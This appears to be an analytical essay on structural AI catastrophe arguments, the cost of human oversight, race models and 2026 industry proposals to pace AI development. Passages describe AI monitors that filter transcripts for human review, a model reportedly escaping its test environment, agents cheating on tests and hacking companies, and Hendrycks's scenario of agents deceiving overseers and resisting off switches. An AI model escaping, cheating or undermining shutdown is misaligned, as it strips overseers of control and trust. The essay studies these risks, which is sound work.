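*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November round met the employee standard either. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan to replace human reviewers with AI ones.

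Other tests point the same way:

- The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index first appeared.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.
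- OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

These results compare AI alone with a human standard or a fixed goal rather than with the same AI plus a supervisor, so they can't show how much time the supervisor would need. For example, a supervisor might repair a nearly finished video in ten minutes or have to start again.

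Evidence on people working with AI mostly concerns speed. Google's engineers and their AI agents finished a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and neither figure separates the people's contribution from the AI's. But both companies now produce software much faster while keeping people in the process.

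Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and humans remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported a Google DeepMind figure that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that people are still part of nearly all the work, but weaker evidence that they improve all of it, because a company can require an engineer's involvement even where the AI would have managed alone.

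A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, though AI could be doing a lot of the work while computing power or human judgement still limits the overall pace. If computing power is the limit, human review done while the chips are busy does not slow growth.

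### What people cost

Wages are probably not the main cost of oversight at the leading labs. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A researcher earning $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, which would be only 15% of the combined cost of the researcher and the agents. Human pay will be a much larger share for everyone but these heaviest users, while the delay caused by oversight is a more general problem.

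Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes how AI moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Suppose a feature used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, writing takes 48 minutes and review still takes two hours, which is now 71% of the total. A rival that skipped review could finish features three and a half times as fast, provided that the features worked.

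This supports Critch, because the delay from checking each piece of work becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI improves. The delay's effect on growth would be smaller than 71%, since companies also have to find customers, buy computers and wait for experiments, and they can review several features at once.

Companies can avoid much of this delay by changing what people check. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read closely. The engineer didn't need to judge every line, because the new program had to do what the old one did and much of the checking could be done by comparing the two.

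A company deciding which product to build has no earlier answer to check its choice against, so oversight by testing works much better for a port like Bun than for the research planning in Epoch's tests.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to narrow down what people must review, and it published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000 before it happened. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most serious.

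Reviewing fifty transcripts a week is a very small burden on a company of Anthropic's size, largely because people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The oversight therefore depends on whether the monitors pick the right ones. That may be a sensible arrangement, but Mohseni's warning about monitors that share the faults of the systems they watch also applies.

The same figures show that the human role is shrinking quickly. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it did none of the measured work entirely alone. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because Claude researched how the tasks were done and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were.

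The share of computing power used for safety gives another rough indication of the disadvantage. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research computing in one week. If this made Anthropic's growth rate 6% lower than its rivals', its size relative to them would fall to 0.58 of its starting value by the time they had grown 10,000-fold. The real disadvantage could be smaller, because safety work also makes products more reliable, or larger, because the figure leaves out staff time and delayed releases.

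### When does checking stop being worth it?

A company has a reason to keep checking its AI's work as long as the mistakes it catches would cost it more than the checks. Suppose a company uses AI to plan pesticide spraying. Having a person check each job costs £4 and catches 80% of the mistakes. A mistake costs the company £200 and its neighbours £800.

| Jobs with a mistake | Company's net gain from checking a job | Net gain including the neighbours |
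|---|---|---|
| 10% | £12.00 | £76.00 |
| 1% | −£2.40 | £4.00 |
| 0.1% | −£3.84 | −£3.20 |

At a 10% error rate, the company checks every job without being told to, and a rival that doesn't will lose money. Most of the work in Epoch's tests is at this stage. As the AI improves, the company stops checking once errors fall below 2.5%, although its neighbours would benefit from checks until errors fell below 0.5%. Between those two rates, competition removes oversight that society as a whole would want to keep. If the company had to pay for its neighbours' losses, it would keep checking until errors fell below 0.5%.

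On these figures, checking below that rate only adds delay. Epoch reached that point with one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it. This can do little harm because a bad chart is easy to spot and replace.

Average costs can be misleading where a rare mistake would be disastrous. If a mistake happens once in a million jobs and a reviewer would catch it 80% of the time, a £4 check on every job is justified when the mistake would cost more than £5 million. But a reviewer who has approved thousands of correct jobs in a row will probably catch it less often, so a hard limit on what the AI can do may be better than human review for preventing rare disasters.

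Companies can't count on customers to pay for checks that mainly protect others. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two congressional committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs considered this a security risk that would take years to undo.

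If they are right, the companies took the savings and left the public with much of the risk. The case doesn't show that the companies gave up oversight to get a lower price. A model can be cheap for many other reasons, and a company may have more control over a model it runs on its own computers than over one it rents. The case is better evidence that buyers will switch quickly to save money, which would make even a moderate oversight penalty hard for a company to bear.

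Keeping humans in control of the largest decisions should slow a company much less than having them check every piece of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's agents were speeding up research while people still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If a company stopped everything for one week a year to make such decisions, its growth rate would be about 2% lower. If it started level with its rivals, it would still be 84% of their size after they had grown 10,000-fold.

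The week would have to give people a real choice, so they would need to understand what the AI had done since the last one. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that humans would keep overseeing the process at DeepMind. Keeping that promise is little disadvantage while people still improve the work. The disadvantage would grow if a competitor could release equally good models sooner by leaving people out.

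## Can rules or agreements stop the competition?

That disadvantage would disappear if the competitor also had to keep people involved. Every structural chain therefore assumes that people who see the danger will fail to agree on such a rule or to enforce it. Models of AI races suggest when they would fail, and the events of 2026 are an early test.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

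A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises that chance by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1% risk of disaster if the team wins, which subtracts about 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where winning is worth half as much and a further cut gains them nothing. They still have equal chances of winning, but now there is a 50% chance of disaster.

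In general, when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, *s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Change from the example | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five teams instead of two | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Capability range doubled (*μ* = 2) | 1 | 0% |

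The last row is safe because differences in capability now mostly decide the race, so skimping on precautions buys less.

Knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe. If each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, the leader cuts its safety just far enough to protect its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.3, because its rival then couldn't overtake it even by dropping all precautions. The lead between two such teams averages a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

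The model makes recklessness more likely by assuming that each team chooses only once, nobody can punish a team that cheats, and the first to finish takes everything. The disaster also comes from an unsafe AI built by the winning team, which is closer to the agentic chain than the structural one. But the incentive is much the same if "safety" means keeping people involved, since a company still gains by involving them slightly less than its rivals do.

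### When does regulating a race help?

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let companies change their behaviour over time by copying those that do better. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback is 60%, and the prize is so large and close that nothing else matters. If a company's expected payoff when both are safe counts as 1, the payoffs are:

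| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both choose to be unsafe and each gets a payoff of 0.6. A rule that made them both safe would benefit both.

At a 20% risk, two unsafe companies would get 1.2 each, and the same rule would make them worse off. At 90%, companies mostly choose safety without a rule. For this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find that regulation helps only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. If the prize is far off, safe companies do much better on their own, and encouraging more risk sometimes gives better results in the model.

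This is a useful warning against regulating without knowing the risk, but it applies less to a catastrophe because the calculation counts only benefits to the companies in the race. If a setback could kill people outside the race, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%.

### Can rivals slow down without a law?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves. In their model, each firm can change the speed of its AI development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

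The firms race if that risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, keeping capability close to what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Even an agreement that nobody can enforce might then be enough to get them to pace themselves, because it could change those expectations.

Suppose the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. In this simplified case, both firms would earn more by pacing than by racing forever if the risk were above about 10% a year.

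This kind of restraint may not help much against gradual disempowerment. If firms replace people step by step and profits keep rising, the firms see no approaching disaster that would end those profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they face a low risk and keep racing, even if the outcome is terrible for everyone else.

People don't always respond to risk as a profit calculation would suggest. Two experiments used a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind took more risks, and that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice and made fewer unsafe choices at the highest level of risk. *Humans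 Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models played the game in more extreme ways than people did, which is a reason not to let them set a company's strategy unsupervised.

The two race models also give opposite results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that firms pace themselves less easily when they can hide new capabilities for a while. The results differ because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and this threat gives both a reason to hold back, but the threat is weaker when a firm can hide its lead.

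AI companies can change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to them. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

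### Is it more like nuclear weapons or climate change?

The main case for optimism in the discussion of Critch's post was Carl Shulman's argument that a few leading powers could force a slowdown to save themselves. Their governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries when far less was at stake, and have so far avoided nuclear war with each other. By Shulman's 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

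Another commenter took some comfort from the number of nuclear near misses. If the world came so close to nuclear war so often without having one, some strong pressure was probably preventing war. By the same reasoning, a series of worsening AI accidents should make governments stop before the worst one.

Shulman's argument holds only if leaders have AI advisers that tell them the truth and the great powers act before small firms and countries can match their AI. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

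The nuclear comparison is weakest for the slowest steps in the structural chain, such as a company replacing its purchasing department with AI. Unlike a missile launch, which kills people at once and makes nobody money, this step kills nobody and saves the company money. Fear of nuclear war also stopped governments from using their weapons, but not from building tens of thousands of them. Critch's companies are more like the countries building up their arsenals, because each addition looks sensible to whoever makes it. Governments did eventually agree to reduce those arsenals, but they could count missiles. It would be much harder to check from abroad whether a person is really making a company's decisions.

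Climate change fits the slow version better, since burning fuel immediately benefits the person who burns it and spreads the damage over everyone else for decades. But AI may be harder to negotiate over. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on cooperation, points out that success in AI often gives the winner a large advantage over its rivals. Cutting emissions alone raises a country's energy costs, but slowing its AI alone might leave it with no power to influence its rivals. The review also notes that AI developers bear more of their own risk, which should encourage caution. That caution helps prevent accidents, but does much less to prevent a general loss of human influence.

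Countries might also loosen their rules to attract business, as they do in version 1c of Critch's story. The pressure to do this depends on the rule, because a company can escape a country's limits on training AI by moving, but can escape limits on what it sells there only by giving up customers. A large market could therefore keep strict rules on sales on its own for some time, at least until automated companies no longer needed its customers.

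Competition hasn't prevented all regulation so far. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three American state laws described reported incidents of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as a warning shot. Such incidents can give politicians a reason to act, but gradual disempowerment might never cause an incident like these.

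### What has anyone agreed to do?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The following month, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult.

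Anthropic's chief executive then called for an industry-wide slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that risk prevention needed time to catch up and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race. The concern is fair, because limiting everyone's progress also protects whoever is ahead. An agreement to slow down could also break antitrust law, so even willing competitors may need a government's permission.

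OpenAI proposed its own plan on November 30, under which AI companies would agree on a series of capability limits, using perplexity as a shared measure (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need common rules to avoid falling behind, and said a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

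OpenAI doesn't want to end the AI race. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, calls for international standards and shared incident reporting while listing an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw problems with basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. This is another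 example of Goodhart's law, which would affect almost any single measure that companies had a strong reason to beat.

Anthropic has also put some limits on itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the company's voluntary steps alongside principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

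If a company produced a new model every six months, a 14-day delay would take up about 8% of that interval, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would take up 33% to 49%. Anthropic is accepting a short delay alone and asking for a much longer one that applies to everyone, as the race models would predict. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the cost.

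Governments and other companies have made proposals too. Microsoft's draft code prioritizes human control of its models over capability, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes a much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start writing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

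| Measure | What it would require | Who has to comply in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | AI companies show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit | Nobody |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of 60 to 90 days, with audits and outside evaluators | Nobody, unless lawmakers pass it |
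| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's models accept being shut down, and fail a task if they can't complete it within the rules | Nobody yet, though a revised code should guide development from 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An end to superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | Experts draft international rules within two years | No government has to limit its weapons, and the rules may not be binding |

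The UN decision shows how slowly countries can agree, even on a narrow subject. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

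Companies can restrain themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they accepted delays that their rivals didn't have to match. But these delays last weeks, and nearly all the company proposals concern the safety of the most capable models. None of these proposals would stop a business from replacing its managers with a model that had passed every test. A slowdown would give people more time to deal with gradual disempowerment, but it wouldn't remove the incentive that drives it.

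### Would the proposed remedies survive competition?

Hendrycks proposes giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. By his own argument, developers will drop either of the first two if it makes a system less competitive, so both depend on institutions that can penalize developers enough to deter them. Such an institution would have to control something its members couldn't easily get elsewhere. Advanced chips are a plausible candidate, because only a few firms can make them. Members would stay as long as losing access to the chips would hurt them more than following the rules, but a country that learned to make its own could leave.

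Under the *Windfall Clause*, AI companies would promise to share extraordinary profits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions it as a way to encourage cooperation. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, if the winner gave the loser a third of its gains, the loser would have half as much as the winner. This would lower enmity from 1 to 0.5, and both teams would take full precautions. Competition is unlikely to eliminate such promises early on, because they cost a company almost nothing until it wins. But enforcing them afterwards would be a problem, since the winner may be more powerful than any court.

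Critch's plan tries to make use of competition. He wants industries that serve people to lobby on humanity's behalf. According to *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, these industries would have to gain enough from AI within about five years to keep pace with machines, and could then support laws that require human involvement. Critch prefers healthcare partly because it is less likely to start an arms race. He expects the United States would worry less if China developed much better hospitals than if it developed much better education or entertainment, which could serve as propaganda.

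Healthcare companies can survive competition while their patients have money, but industries that serve people could still become a smaller part of the economy. Suppose these industries start with 60% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grows by 30%. After ten years their share would be 22%, and their lobbying power would probably have fallen with it. They would need to secure lasting protection before most people could see why it was necessary. They might not want to, because hospitals also benefit from cheap machines and could oppose anything that made those machines more expensive.

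Laws requiring human involvement expose industries most directly to competition. A mine that has to employ people will usually produce more expensive copper than an automated mine abroad, so a country that passes such a law must either tax imports or accept losing the industry. Critch says preventing this outcome would take permanent global coordination. Healthcare companies could help persuade their own governments, but those governments would still have to reach an agreement with rival governments.

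## Which premises take the place of goal misspecification?

If rival governments reached that agreement, the Production Web would probably never form. But an AI with the wrong goals could still take power, because a promise to keep people involved doesn't change the AI's goals. The structural and agentic arguments can fail at different points, so it helps to list what each one assumes.

In the agentic chain, goal misspecification explains why a capable AI acts against people, resists correction, and doesn't stop once it has a little power. An argument that drops this premise needs another explanation for each of these behaviors.

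The shortest structural argument explains very little about what replaces goal misspecification. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024, for AI Impacts) states the argument from destructive competition in two premises. The first is that competition can produce outcomes nobody wants, either because behaviour spreads if it survives well, or because each side's best strategy is risky for everyone, as with nuclear weapons. The second is that AI will intensify such competition.

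AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives examples of how AI could make competition more harmful. Shoppers don't compare every price, so a company can treat its staff better than it has to and still survive. If AI always found the cheapest seller, the company could no longer do this. A company could also use AI to find pesticides whose harm is harder to trace back to it. Both examples are plausible, but neither threatens humanity, and AI Impacts knows of no case where competition has had so bad a result. It adds that AI could make some of these situations better.

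To get from fiercer competition to catastrophe, the longer structural arguments rely on some or all of these premises:

1. *Delegation*: handing work and decisions to AI wins contests.
2. *Lost leverage*: people lose the leverage that made institutions serve them.
3. *Failed coordination*: people who see the danger can't agree to stop it, or can't enforce an agreement.
4. *Irreversibility*: people can't get their influence back.
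5. *Harm*: lost influence leads to death or lasting harm.

Researchers can look for goal misspecification in a particular AI system, but most of these five premises concern whole economies and governments, which makes them much harder to test in advance.

### The five arguments side by side

| | What starts it | What keeps it going | Why people don't correct it | What finally harms people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
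| Agentic chain | Training gives a capable AI the wrong goal | Power helps with almost any goal | The AI resists | The AI uses its power for its own goal |
| Production Web | Automated companies beat those that people run | Any company that slows down loses business | Companies and states can't agree to stop, and later depend on the web | Companies use up land, water and oxygen |
| Proxy optimisation | Institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure | Better numbers bring money and approval | People can't tell that the numbers mislead them | Human values have little effect on the future, or machines seize control of the measurements |
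| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | Institutions that need fewer people do better | People lose the money, votes and strikes they would need | People can't steer the future, and perhaps can't afford necessities |
| Natural selection | Some AI variants spread faster than others | Selfish variants have an advantage | Developers who reject them lose out, and AI starts designing AI | Selfish AI systems take power and resources |

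In Hendrycks's argument, misaligned AI is a result of natural selection rather than a premise. At the start, every agent may be doing exactly what its operator asked, even if one was told not to get caught. Selection then favours agents that deceive people and protect themselves. In his story, these agents persuade their overseers that off switches are a liability, and become so entangled in power grids and financial systems that people can hardly remove them. From then on, the story resembles the second half of the agentic chain. Hendrycks explains the origin of the bad goals differently, but his argument still depends on them.

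Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides the arguments by how the catastrophe happens. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

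This division doesn't match the one between agentic and structural chains. Critch's flash war is structural but sudden, while an AI with the wrong goals could gather power over decades. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes deliberate attacks, so it is partly about misuse. It relies less on competition than the Production Web does, because distrust and broken infrastructure are the main reasons people fail to recover.

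### Removing one premise at a time

| If this premise were false | Chains that would stop | Chains that could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI systems have the wrong goals | Agentic chain, natural selection | Gradual disempowerment, and parts of the Production Web and proxy optimisation |
| Delegation wins contests | Production Web, gradual disempowerment, natural selection | Agentic chain, and proxy optimisation in institutions without rivals |
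| People lose their leverage | Production Web, gradual disempowerment | Agentic chain, proxy optimisation, and natural selection if people reward the wrong systems |
| Coordination fails | Production Web, natural selection | Agentic chain, and the other two if people notice too late |
| The loss is irreversible | All five | None |
| Lost influence leads to lasting harm | All five | None |

The agentic chain also depends on the last two premises, because a takeover that people could undo, or that left them flourishing, wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. An AI with the wrong goals has a reason to keep its power and to use it for something other than people's welfare, which supports both premises. The structural chains don't assume such an AI, so both premises need other support.

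The delegation premise can hold before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against independent AI agents. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people value while people still do some of it. So evidence that people still improve AI's work is only partly reassuring.

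### What if every AI did what its operator wanted?

If every AI system, including every later version, were intent-aligned, the agentic chain would stop. Natural selection would stop too, provided that no operator asked for a ruthless agent. Proxy optimisation would continue only where operators really wanted the wrong target, like the police chief who wants fewer reported crimes. If the alignment covered only today's systems, selection could still produce misaligned successors.

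The Production Web is harder to classify. Rohin Shah judged that both it and Christiano's 2021 story need failures of alignment and coordination. He found the two stories quite similar, although Critch presents the problem as failed coordination and Christiano as failed alignment. He thought that greatly reducing either failure would make both stories implausible. Shah thought technical researchers should lean towards intent alignment, but that a researcher's own interests mattered more than this choice.

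Shah's judgement fits the stories as Critch wrote them. But if the companies stay loyal to their owners and only poison a shared environment, as the three farming companies do, the failure to coordinate is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a test with two AI companies. Company A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power, while company B wants its people to stay in charge. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the leader wins everything. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and still defer to B's people, who therefore have nearly a 50% chance of keeping control.

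If alignment isn't solved, B spends a month on safety work, which has a 50% chance of success. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its people keep control in one case out of six. Greenblatt concluded that failed alignment, rather than gradual disempowerment, would cause most of that loss. This is convincing if B has to delay for alignment only once. If every new generation of AI needed another month's delay, B would keep falling behind. The example also assumes that somebody at B wants people to stay in charge.

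Gradual disempowerment holds up best under this test, because loyal AI is most useful to people who still have some power. Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child king whose advisers are far more competent than he is. If the advisers are loyal, the king may do well. An analogy from the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay is less hopeful. It imagines monkeys whose human representatives sincerely defend their interests. The monkeys' valuable forest lies next to a city where humans make all the important decisions, and the other humans care only about their own growth and security. The monkeys lose out even though their representatives can see what is happening.

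But the monkeys never owned the city, while people start out owning nearly everything. Loyal AI could help them keep it, at least if they act early. The analogy is a much better fit for people who own little than for humanity as a whole. One commenter on gradual disempowerment suggested that the richest people's AI advisers could disempower more than 99% of humans simply because those humans were poor. That would be terrible, but some humans would still be in control.

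Readers of Critch's post also disagreed about whether this is the right premise to test. The reviewer who doubted that markets are so efficient still considered the post one of the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, because it showed that catastrophe doesn't require an agent to take over the world. Another reader accepted that structural problems exist but thought that most of the danger came from agents and that the post therefore distracted people from the main danger. Removing premises can't settle this disagreement, because it can show that a chain works without a misaligned agent but not how likely the chain is.

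### What if rivals could agree?

If companies and states could make and enforce any agreement they liked, the Production Web would stop, even though some AI systems might have the wrong goals, because every company in it would prefer a deal. Natural selection would also stop if the agreement covered which systems people may copy.

Coordination would also be more effective against the agentic chain than the table suggests. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that people could agree not to build any AI above an acceptable level of risk, which would give them time to solve alignment. A developer with no rivals could keep testing, and Carl Shulman saw competition as the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

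It would do less against proxy optimisation, because people who believe the good news see no problem to negotiate over. Another commenter thought Critch and Christiano differed in practice on whether constant vigilance could work. If AI systems pursue a slightly wrong target without deception, good regulators and weaker competition might keep them in check indefinitely. In Christiano's 2021 story, people try something like this, and it works until the machines take control of the sensors.

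Whether people would try to coordinate in time is a separate question. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that limits it. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, sometimes long before it can do it, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

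This is a good objection to any account in which people don't resist until they have lost their leverage, because people who are afraid early can act while they still have some. But Jedlička also expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, and conflict doesn't reliably lead to a good agreement. One country's workers might block automation while a rival country goes ahead. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could lead to war instead of a treaty.

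### How would a small share become nothing?

The harm premise gets the least attention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a chain in which AI displaces workers, people lose their autonomy, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It also recommends meeting people's economic needs, which would break the chain at that last step.

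Wages could fall below what a person needs to live. AI Impacts quotes the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model suggested that machine intelligence has *Malthusian* implications, meaning that the population of workers grows until wages fall to subsistence. If a copy of an AI costs £1 an hour to run and does the same work as a person, owners will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than £1, so wages fall towards that level. Someone who needs £5 an hour to live can't survive on those wages. This could leave people without property destitute, but it doesn't take anything from those who live on rent or dividends.

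Land is a bigger problem, because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose people spend half their income on renting land, while AI-run companies spend a twentieth of theirs. Everyone pays the same rent per acre, so people's share of the land equals their share of total spending on it:

| Size of the economy | People's share of income | People's total income | People's share of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
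| 100 | 50% | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |

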